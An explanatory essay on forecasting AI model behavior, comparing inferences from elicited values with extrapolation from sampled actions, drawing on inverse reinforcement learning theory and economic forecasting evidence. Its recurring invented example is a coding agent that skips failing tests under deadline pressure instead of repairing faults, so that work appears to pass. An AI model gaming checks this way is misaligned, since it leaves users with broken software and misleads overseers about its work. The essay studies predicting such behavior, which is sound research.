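# Forecasting AI behavior from elicited values and from sampled actions

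## Two ways to forecast what a model will do

Forecasting an AI model's behavior means estimating what the model will do in a situation before anyone has watched it there. These models are mostly large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text. They answer questions and, once developers connect them to tools such as a command line, carry out tasks as agents. Developers test the models before release, but users then make requests that no tester thought of. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organization GovAI, Alan Chan warned that test results can mislead a developer who does not know how they carry over to this wider use.

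One way to forecast what a model will do is to ask it what it cares about, or have it choose between outcomes, and then work out what something with those values would do. The other is to run the model many times, count how often it does each thing, and expect similar frequencies in future. Employers use both methods when they ask a job candidate about honesty and then call the candidate's last employer.

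Knowing a model's goals can help forecast what it will do in situations where it hasn't been observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. That description lets an observer anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes. A tally of what bears did in past winters doesn't, but it requires no assumption about what the bear wants.

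### Words or actions, goals or none

A *stated preference* is what a model says it values, or says it would choose, when someone asks it directly. A *revealed preference* is a ranking or trade-off that an observer infers from the model's choices. The distinction comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice, without any reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. An observer can use revealed preferences without deciding whether to define preferences by choice alone. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a study of human choosers, uses "revealed" for any preference inferred from observable choice, whether it existed beforehand or formed at the moment of choosing.

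Researchers disagree about which of a language model's preferences count as stated and which as revealed. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), stated preferences are the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts, and revealed preferences are its decisions in concrete scenarios, such as one in which it supposedly controls a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley is hypothetical and that the model had no good reason to think it faced a real choice. In their own experiments, the model names the task it prefers and then has to do it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ask models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, and call the answers stated preferences.

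The objection has some merit. Nobody knows whether doing a dull task is bad for a model in the way that wasting an hour is bad for a person, but requiring the model to do the task turns its choice into an action, and the forecaster wants to predict actions. *Elicited values* is a convenient name for whatever a measuring procedure yields, whether it uses direct questions or abstract choices between outcomes.

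An *inferred utility* assigns each option a number, fitted to the observed choices so that options with higher numbers should be chosen more often. When actions unfold over time, as in a game, researchers call these numbers rewards and call the fitting inverse reinforcement learning. An *action-based forecast* uses the frequencies or patterns of sampled actions and attributes no goal to the model.

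An inferred utility is itself built from choices, so utilities and actions are not rival kinds of evidence. A forecaster decides separately what evidence to collect and whether to explain it in terms of goals. Here are the combinations for an agent that sometimes skips a failing test while fixing software.

| | No goals attributed | Goals attributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Words as data** | Ask the agent how often it would skip a test, and take the answer as the forecast | Ask what it values, or which of two described outcomes it prefers, and derive its conduct from that |
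| **Actions as data** | Count how often it has skipped tests | Fit a utility to the occasions when it skipped and when it did not, and compute the next choice from it |

Transport planning offers an old example of both ways to forecast from actions. Around 1970, planners relied on gravity models. They divided a city into zones, counted trips from a household survey, and made the flow between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time. The economist Daniel McFadden, looking back in Access Magazine, called these models "nonbehavioral", since they didn't represent travelers' decisions. In 1971 he proposed modeling each traveler's choices, such as whether to take a car or a bus. Both methods used records of real trips. McFadden added travelers' aims because gravity models couldn't usefully predict what would happen if the city rerouted a bus line or opened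 a railway.

### From pairs of options to a ranking

Experimenters elicit a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between two options at a time, which most people find easier than ranking a long list. They repeat each question with the order reversed because many models favor the option in a particular position. The result for each pair is the proportion of times the model chose one option over the other. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that such proportions approach the true choice probabilities as the number of repetitions grows.

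The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns choice proportions into a scale. Suppose a model picks task A over task B in 75% of trials, and B over C in 75%, or odds of 3 to 1 each time. Elo multiplies these odds, so the model should pick A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even though it was never given that pair. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so A scores about 191 points above B and 382 above C. With a gap of 600 points, the model should pick the higher option about 97% of the time. With many options and some inconsistent answers, no set of scores fits exactly, so a computer finds the set that makes the observed choices most probable. Wang and colleagues fit their Elo scores in roughly this way, with an extra term for each model's tendency to pick the option in one position.

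The psychologist Louis Thurstone had reached a similar scale in 1927 from an idea about noise. On his account the appeal of an option varies from one comparison to the next, in a bell curve around an average, and the option with the greater appeal at that moment wins. If the two options vary independently, with averages μ(A) and μ(B) and variances σ²(A) and σ²(B), then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

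where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Mazeika and colleagues fit this formula to language models, estimating an average and a variance for every outcome. On the invented numbers, with equal variances, it puts A over C at 91% instead of Elo's 90%.

Both are *random utility models*: the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and each utility is a fixed part V plus a random part. The most widely used version is the logit. For any number of options,

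P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [ exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(n)) ]

and for two options this reduces to

P(A) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))) )

which is the Elo formula in different units. McFadden derives it from random parts that are independent of one another and share a particular lopsided distribution, in which the chance of a value below y is exp(−exp(−y)). The useful feature for forecasting is that V can depend on measurable features of the situation. Wang and colleagues, for example, let a model choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same chore, and fit the log odds of choosing the shorter one as a straight line in the logarithm of its length. A line of this kind gives a probability for lengths that nobody has tried.

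The formula also assumes that preferences do not form cycles. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three utilities can reproduce those choices. Another assumption is that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged, and McFadden gives a counterexample. Suppose people are indifferent between a bicycle and a pony, and a shop then adds a second bicycle that differs only in color. Customers split evenly on every pair, so all three utilities are equal and the logit gives each item a probability of one third. But half the customers would presumably still choose the pony, and the other half would split between the bicycles. Utilities that fit every pairwise choice perfectly can therefore mispredict the choice among all three.

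### What counts as a good prediction

A researcher who had tested the shop's utilities only on more pairs would not have noticed a problem, because that would have tested held-out prediction rather than transfer. In *held-out prediction*, the researcher sets aside some data of the same kind as the rest, fits the utilities to the rest, and then tries to predict the data set aside. *Transfer* means using the same utilities, without refitting them, to predict a different kind of situation. Success at held-out prediction shows that the utilities capture a regularity in the choices, but it is little evidence of how far that regularity extends. Researchers call a new situation *out of distribution* when it is unlike those that supplied the data.

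Chan proposes to test forecasters directly. They see a model's results on one set of tests and predict its results on a second set, which they are not allowed to run, and a judge scores the predictions. How much this shows depends on how the second set differs from the first. It might have more varied inputs for the same kind of task, which is close to held-out prediction, or it might give the model new tools or a different task.

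A correlation across models also differs from a prediction about one of them. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) first compares two rankings of the same 16 values within each model, one from abstract questions and one from choices in dilemmas. It then compares models with each other. Across the 16 models with a published capability score, capability and agreement between the two rankings had a correlation of 0.58 under one way of asking the questions. This correlation concerns which models are more consistent than others, and a developer could not use it to predict which value will win in a given model's next dilemma. Likewise, if agents that profess more care skip fewer tests on average, a buyer can use that fact to choose between agents, but not necessarily to predict on which tasks the chosen agent will skip tests.

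The studies measure success in several ways. *Accuracy* is the share of forecasts that are correct. For yes-or-no questions, Chan treats a score near 50% as a sign of poor understanding, which is reasonable when the two answers are about equally common. Accuracy is the wrong measure for rare behavior. If an agent skips a test in 2% of tasks, a forecaster who always answers "no" scores 98% without learning anything about when the agent skips.

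*Log loss* takes the forecaster's confidence into account. It is the average of −ln(p) over all cases, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.69, and the penalty grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

*Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's ρ, compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the sizes of the values, so a forecaster who estimates the risks in three situations at 1%, 2% and 3% gets a ρ of 1 even if the true rates are 10%, 50% and 90%.

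### An invented example: the coding agent and the deadline

An imaginary coding agent is supposed to repair software until it passes a set of automatic tests, but it sometimes skips a failing test instead of fixing the fault. Its developers rate the deadline pressure of each task on a scale. The agent skipped a test 10 times in 1,000 tasks at pressure 0 and 30 times in 1,000 tasks at pressure 1. A customer now has a task at pressure 5, a level at which nobody has tried the agent.

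The simplest action-based forecast pools all the observed tasks. The agent skipped in 40 of 2,000, so the forecast is 2%. A forecaster with a logit utility model instead estimates how pressure affects skipping. At pressure 0 the odds of skipping are 10 to 990, which gives log odds of −4.60. At pressure 1 the odds are 30 to 970, which gives log odds of −3.48. Under the model, one unit of pressure therefore raises the utility of skipping, relative to repairing, by 1.12. If utility is linear in pressure, the log odds at pressure 5 are about 1.00, which gives a 73% chance that the agent skips.

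| Forecast | Log loss if the agent skips | Log loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled frequency, 2% | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Logit utility, 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |

One task is not enough to show which forecasting method is better. Over many tasks at pressure 5, the utility forecast has a lower average loss than the pooled frequency if the agent skips in more than about 26% of them, and a higher average loss if it skips in fewer.

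On the kind of task the developers have already seen, the two forecasts perform almost equally well. For fresh tasks at pressures 0 and 1, assuming the true rates are 1% and 3%, the average loss per task is about 0.098 for the pooled frequency and 0.095 for the utility. The forecasts differ widely only at pressure 5, mostly because the utility forecast assumes a straight line. Thurstone's bell curve, fitted to the same 40 skips with utility again linear in pressure, gives 46% instead of 73%. Even if the logit is correct, so few skips leave a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 98%. The agent may also have no such utility. It might treat all deadlines alike, in which case the skip rate would stay near 3% at higher pressures.

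Without attributing goals to the agent, an observer can also make forecasts other than the pooled figure. A straight line through the two frequencies gives 11% at pressure 5, and a statistician could fit the same logistic curve and call it a pattern. Attributing a goal adds a claim about other behavior. If the agent skips tests because it highly values finishing on time, it should also write less thorough documentation and ask fewer questions when the deadline is close. A forecaster can predict both without having counted how often they happen.

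A model of goals therefore makes bolder forecasts, but they help only if the model's structure is right, and a good fit to the data does not guarantee that. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI for which two different internal models of the patient fit everything an observer has seen but lead to opposite treatments once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure fixed. The developers of the coding agent have a similar problem. Another thousand tasks at pressures 0 and 1 would let them estimate the slope between those two points precisely, but they would need to test higher pressures to learn whether the line continues.

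## Theory: what past behavior can and cannot reveal

Developers who cannot test an agent at higher pressures have to extrapolate from what they have seen. Ng and Russell (2000) make a well-known argument for extrapolating through the agent's goals in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper on how to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. They call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

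A reward differs from a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A taxi driver's policy has an entry for every street corner and destination, while the driver's reward might need only a few numbers, such as the weights on travel time and tolls. If the city closes a bridge, the old policy still sends the driver toward it, but the same reward combined with a new map produces a detour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a forecaster on this idea in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, using over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. They used the inferred rewards to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress.

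### From rewards to actions and back

An environment in this theory has states, actions, and *dynamics*, which are the probabilities T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Taking action a in state s earns a reward f(s,a). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to make the total discounted reward large.

Someone who watches an agent that always takes the best action learns which action is best but not by how much. The maximum entropy version of the theory, which the taxi researchers developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), allows for noise. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a refinement of it the most popular formulation of the problem. The agent receives a bonus for randomness, with weight λ, on top of its rewards. Its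 choices then follow the logit formula, with the utility of an action replaced by a number Q that also counts the future:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = λ · ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and π(a|s) is the policy. A large λ makes the choices nearly random, and as λ shrinks toward 0, the probability that the agent picks the best action approaches 1. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent also chooses by the logit formula, but it scores each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on.

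These equations lead from a reward to a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning runs them backward:

1. Record which actions the agent takes in each state and where they lead, and estimate the policy and the dynamics from the counts.
2. Guess a reward, and solve the equations for the policy that it implies.
3. Adjust the reward until the implied policy makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.
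4. To forecast behavior in a new environment, put the new dynamics into the equations, keep the reward, and solve them again.

The forecast depends on which reward comes out of the third step, and usually a great many rewards fit equally well.

### One pattern of behavior, many rewards

As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behavior by an agent that always takes a best action, because every action is then optimal. Under the maximum entropy model, an agent with a constant reward would instead pick all actions equally often, which avoids this problem but leaves a subtler one.

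Suppose the coding agent can meet its deadline only by skipping the failing test instead of repairing the fault, and it skips the test in 75% of runs. When λ is 1, odds of 3 to 1 mean that Q is higher for skipping than for repairing by ln 3, or about 1.10. Let γ be 0.9. The agent might get no reward for either action and a reward of 1.22 for being on time one step later, since 0.9 × 1.22 ≈ 1.10. Or it might get a reward of 1.10 for the act of skipping and none for being on time. Both explanations fit the 75% exactly, as do any number of mixtures of the two.

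Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of rewards that fit. Pick any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy with those values:

f(s,a) = λ · ln π(a|s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · v(s′) + v(s)

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Ten numbers in the reward therefore remain undetermined, one for each state, however long the observer watches.

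This freedom is closely related to *potential shaping*, which Ng and two co-authors described in 1999. They attach a number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so the best course of action stays the same. Setting Φ to 1.22 for being on time and to 0 elsewhere turns the first explanation of the skipped tests into the second by moving the reward back one step, from the outcome to the action that caused it.

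### When the environment changes

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity that a data source leaves about the reward with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. The ambiguity doesn't matter for an application if every reward consistent with the data gives the same answer. For example, it doesn't affect the forecast of someone who expects more tasks of the same kind, since both explanations predict a skip rate of 75%.

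Now the developers add a review that makes the work late whenever the agent skips a test, and a tool that makes repairs quick enough to finish on time. The skip rate falls to 25% if the agent values punctuality, but stays at 75% if it values skipping.

Past behavior reveals even less if rewards can depend on where an action leads. Before the change, skipping never made the work late, so the observations put no limit on the reward for skipping when it does make the work late. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever expected rewards one picks for the actions whose dynamics have changed, some reward function has exactly those values in the new environment and still fits all the behavior in the old one. The result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state, which simpler models rule out.

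Economists call their version of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy, so a model fitted under the old policy will mispredict behavior under the new one. Cao and colleagues cite him to explain why a forecaster needs the specific reward the agent acts on, not just one that reproduces its behavior.

One solution is to allow rewards for states but not for actions, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) do in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the coding example, this keeps the reward for being on time and discards the reward for skipping. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics link the states closely enough, a state-only reward that fits the behavior equals the true one up to a constant and therefore holds under any dynamics.

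They tested the idea on simulated robots. A four-legged "ant" learned to run, and their program inferred a reward from its movements. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The new policy scored 130.3 on average, against −58.8 for a direct copy of the old policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. When nothing changed, though, the restriction lowered the score. On another simulated runner, the half-cheetah, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 891.9, against 1,839.8 for one trained on an unrestricted reward and 1,642.8 for a copied policy.

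Applying Fu and colleagues' result to forecasting requires care, because they wanted to train robots and let the new policy learn to walk again. If the original ant had lost two legs without further training, it would presumably have floundered much as its copy did, and the copy would have predicted its behavior better than the reward. A reward predicts what an agent will do in a new environment only if the agent works out again how to pursue it.

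### Watching in more than one environment

A forecaster can also avoid restricting the reward and collect more varied data. Suppose that the developers observe the agent under both sets of rules and find that it skips in 75% of runs under the old rules and 60% under the new ones. Write r for the reward for skipping and w for the value of being on time. The log odds give two equations:

r + 0.9w = 1.10

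r − 0.9w = 0.41

The solution is r = 0.75 and w = 0.39, so the agent values both. We can then forecast the skip rate under a third set of rules, where the work is on time whatever the agent does. Only r matters there, and the forecast is 68%.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine an agent's reward up to a constant, if the same reward drives the agent in both and the dynamics or discount rates differ in a suitable way. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition on the two environments that can be checked with a matrix calculation. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who designs the environments. With complete freedom of design, a small number of environments removes all the ambiguity that experiments can remove.

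The proofs assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. With limited data, the environments must also differ enough for the observer to tell the agent's possible values apart. Suppose that under the changed rules a skipped test makes the work late only 5% of the time, and repairs still make it late. If the agent cares only about punctuality, its skip rate falls from 75% to 74%, and if it cares only about skipping, the rate stays at 75%. An observer would need roughly 14,000 runs under each set of rules to detect that difference with reasonable confidence.

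In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case where the error is as large as possible. Their agent is rewarded for being in one of two states, the good state. Its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so it acts nearly at random in both. The two environments formally satisfy the condition of Rolland and colleagues. Yet a reward with the wrong sign, which penalizes the good state, fits the agent's behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state. The probability that it stays is 66% under the true reward and 36% under the wrong one.

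Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that if the two environments are sufficiently different, a reward that nearly fits both leads to nearly optimal behavior under any dynamics. They show that a single environment is enough if the dynamics change only slightly. For a developer, this suggests varying the consequences of the agent's actions widely during testing, even if that means fewer runs in each setting.

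All of these results assume that the agent has the same goal in every environment. The data can sometimes conflict with this assumption, because with several states and actions, two environments give more equations than unknowns, and there may be no reward that satisfies them all. The observer then knows that an assumption is wrong, but not whether the goal changed or the agent does not choose by the logit formula.

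Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to have the agent choose between short sequences of events. Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent chooses by applying the logit formula to the sequences' total rewards, enough choices reveal the reward of every transition that can occur. Noise helps because how often the agent picks one sequence over another reveals how much better that sequence is, while error-free choices would reveal only the ranking. In theory, then, preference questions can reveal more about a goal than watching the agent pursue it. But the answers help a forecaster only if the same goal drives the agent's answers and actions.

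### Telling goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. When the coding agent skips a test, the observer infers that the agent valued skipping it, allowing for some noise. But the agent may have skipped it because it misread the deadline. If it misreads every deadline in the same way, an observer using the logit model will mistake the repeated error for a preference.

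*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that observation alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from its biases. The paper describes an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is.

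The usual remedy for such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner is just a record of its behavior.
- The agent maximizes its immediate reward and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does.
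- The agent minimizes its immediate reward and gets −1 for whatever it in fact does.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reasonable explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and plans so badly that it does the same things.

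This problem is more serious for someone who wants to serve the agent's preferences than for someone who wants to predict its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so can predict every action in the original environment. The twin is harmless for forecasting even in a new environment, because the two reversals cancel out there too. But the three absurd explanations can mislead a forecaster, because each implies that the agent will act exactly as before when the dynamics change. A forecaster who prefers short explanations would therefore expect the coding agent to keep skipping tests after the rules change, whether or not it cares about deadlines.

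One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, so the reasonable explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but argue that their result holds in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Another reply is that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this too, and infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient.

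Armstrong and Mindermann describe attempts to infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise, then adapts it to an agent that makes systematic errors.

The assumptions are probably easier to justify for an AI agent than for a person, because developers can experiment on it freely. They can forbid the coding agent to skip tests and see whether it can make the repairs. If it can, inability does not explain the skipping. They can also state the deadline more clearly and see whether the skip rate changes. Such tests make the remaining alternatives more contrived, but they do not refute the theorem, because some planner will always fit the new results too.

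### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Bellot and colleagues show that forecasts can fail even when the agent's goal is known. In their analysis, the observer sees the agent's utility, and the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility. But the observer cannot see the agent's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what.

They assume that the agent is *grounded* in the environment where the observer has watched it, meaning that for every decision, the agent's world model gives each outcome its true probability in that environment. That may be reasonable for an agent trained there for a long time. The environment then changes, and the observer tries to predict what the agent will do. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly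 predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. With only two possible decisions, these conditions are equivalent.

Their first theorem concerns an intervention that fixes a variable Z at the value z, whatever would normally have determined it. Let c be the information available to the agent, and let the utility Y range from 0 to 1. For each decision d, the observer's records supply three numbers. The share of cases in which the agent had information c and Z was at z is q(d), the average utility in those cases is u(d), and the share of cases in which Z had some other value is m(d). The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

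u(d) · q(d) / [ q(d) + m(d) ] > [ u(d\*) · q(d\*) + m(d\*) ] / [ q(d\*) + m(d\*) ]

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that the agent could believe d to have after the intervention. The second is the highest that it could believe d* to have. If the first is larger than the second, the agent will not take d*.

For the cases that m(d) counts, nobody has recorded what would have happened if Z had been forced to z, so the agent may believe anything about that outcome. The more often z occurred naturally, the fewer of these cases there are.

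The medical AI shows how this works. It chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. The patient's blood pressure is at level 1 in 40% of cases. These are the results, as shares of all patients who receive the treatment in question:

| | Level 1, patient does well | Level 1, patient does badly | Other level, patient does well | Other level, patient does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
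| **Treatment 0** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| **Treatment 1** | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Treatment 1 is better for patients at level 1, and the two treatments are equally good for the others. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. The observer cannot conclude that the AI will choose treatment 1, because the observer does not know what the AI believes about the 60% of patients who would not have been at level 1 without the drug. The AI might expect each treatment to help anywhere from none to all of them. The success rate it expects overall is therefore between 40% and 100% for treatment 1, and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0.

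The *preference gap* is the difference between the two expected utilities. It is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in the worst case for treatment 1 and 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 in the worst case for treatment 0. Both are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. In the other, the rates are 40% and 80%, so the AI chooses treatment 0.

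The theorem is about guarantees. A forecaster who only wants good odds might still bet on treatment 1, because most of the range of its possible advantage over treatment 0 (−0.4 to 0.8) is positive. But the forecaster can't turn that range into a probability without deciding which world models are likely, and the table gives no information about that.

The observer can sometimes obtain a guarantee. If more than two thirds of the patients had naturally been at level 1, with the same success rates within that group, treatment 0 could be ruled out. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the range. Weaker knowledge usually widens it:

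| What the observer knows | Guaranteed gap, 1 over 0 | Guaranteed gap, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The utility, the AI's beliefs about the old environment, and the exact change | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI has its own idea of success, which agrees with the recorded one in at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
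| That 90% of the new patients are at level 1, but not why | −0.55 | −1 |
| Only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

A guaranteed gap of −1 means that past behavior does not help. In the first row, the observer already knows the goal exactly, so uncertainty about beliefs is enough to make the forecast fail. The third row adds some uncertainty about the goal. If nothing connects the AI's own idea of success with the recorded one, both gaps fall to −1.

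*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn an agent's beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world, whereas this method infers the model from the policy and many known goals. The agent chooses between two goals that it cannot both reach, and its choice reveals which it is more likely to reach. Enough of these choices make it possible to reconstruct the world's dynamics. The error shrinks as the agent becomes able to complete longer sequences of subgoals, but the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveal nothing about the dynamics.

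This makes capable agents easier to interpret in one respect, but the proof covers only agents that can observe the whole state of their environment. The medical example depends on hidden differences between patients, so the method would not show which treatment the AI prefers.

### Extrapolating without goals

A forecaster might ignore an agent's goals and beliefs and rely on its past behavior. The medical AI has good reason to choose treatment 1 for most of its current patients, since it succeeds in 60% of all cases and treatment 0 in 40%. A tally of its decisions would therefore predict treatment 1 for patients on the second drug. That forecast is correct only if the drug doesn't change the AI's choice, and under the second world model it does. Bellot and colleagues trace the difficulty to a theorem about causation, by which data from a system nobody has interfered with cannot by themselves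 establish what it will do after an intervention. The theorem applies equally to tallies of past decisions and to theories about the agent's goals.

The tally gives the same forecasts as one particular inferred reward, the one for an agent that ignores consequences. This follows from the formula of Cao and colleagues. If every state has the same value, the terms for the future reduce to a constant, and the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its frequency, plus that constant. An agent with this reward cares only about its current action, so it behaves the same under any dynamics. A forecaster who uses the tally to project old frequencies into a new environment also assumes that behavior will stay the same. For the coding agent, this reward corresponds to the explanation that it values skipping and does not care about the deadline.

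More elaborate statistical forecasts replace this assumption with others, such as the shape of a trend line. A forecaster who averages over similar tasks has to decide which tasks are similar, and might group them by deadline, programming language, or who will read the code. Each grouping can fit the old tasks well yet give a different forecast for a new one.

Developers can test the tally's assumption by changing an action's consequences while keeping the rest of the task the same. For example, they could give the coding agent its usual tight deadline but tell it that skipping tests will now make the work late, while making repairs will get it done on time. If its skip rate stays near 75%, the tally was the better guide, and if it falls toward 25%, the reward for punctuality was the better guide. The agent must understand and believe the new rule, because otherwise the rate could stay at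 75% even if punctuality is all the agent cares about.

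## Evidence from people: models of motives against extrapolation from past choices

Economists often see how people respond when the consequences of their actions change, because governments change taxes, open railways and redraw school districts. Anyone who forecast the response can later compare the forecast with what people did.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticized the large statistical models that economists then used for forecasting. Economists estimated the models' coefficients from past data and kept them fixed when comparing policies, as if households and firms would make decisions in the same way under each policy. Lucas granted that the models forecast well over a few months, but this was partly because forecasters refitted them and corrected for their latest errors, which they cannot do for a policy that has not yet begun.

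One of his examples concerns inflation and output. A seller sees the price of her own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She therefore produces more whenever prices rise faster than she expected:

output above trend = b · (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician who observes many such years will find a reliable relationship between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, sellers come to expect 4% and output returns to trend, whereas a statistician relying on the earlier relationship would predict that output stays 1% above trend.

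Knowing what people want does not solve this problem if the forecaster is wrong about what they expect. An earlier study of a 1962 tax credit for investment implicitly assumed that firms thought the credit was permanent. Lucas calculated that the effect would be about 4.5 times as large if firms expected such credits to last about a year and then disappear for five. He concluded that people's responses are predictable only if they and the forecaster have the same understanding of the new policy. Lucas explains how extrapolation can fail but does not test whether a model of motives forecasts better.

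### Forecasts made before a change

McFadden found a test in BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. Nobody had ever ridden it, so there were no past frequencies to extrapolate. His logit model described each way of traveling by features such as waiting time and the distance to the nearest stop, and estimated from existing trips how much each feature mattered to commuters. To the model, the railway was just a new combination of these features. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, compares the forecast with what the same commuters reported in 1975, after the railway had opened:

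| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. It was a weak benchmark, since McFadden says it was based loosely on gravity models and partly on enthusiasm for the project. He also says his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus. A logit model would overestimate bus use if commuters saw trains and buses as close substitutes, like the two bicycles in the shop.

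Boston provided a stricter test in 2014, when it changed which public schools each family could apply to. A typical applicant to one kindergarten grade gained three schools, lost sixteen and kept nine. Pathak and Shi had published forecasts from random utility models before the change. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017), they evaluated these forecasts and compared them with those from a simple rule that did not assume families maximize utility.

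The simple rule did as well as the utility models in one of the two grades studied. The utility models erred mainly because they relied on a separate, inaccurate forecast of who would apply. When Pathak and Shi gave both methods the characteristics of the actual applicants, the utility models did better. Refitting the models to the new choices did not significantly improve their predictions, which suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same.

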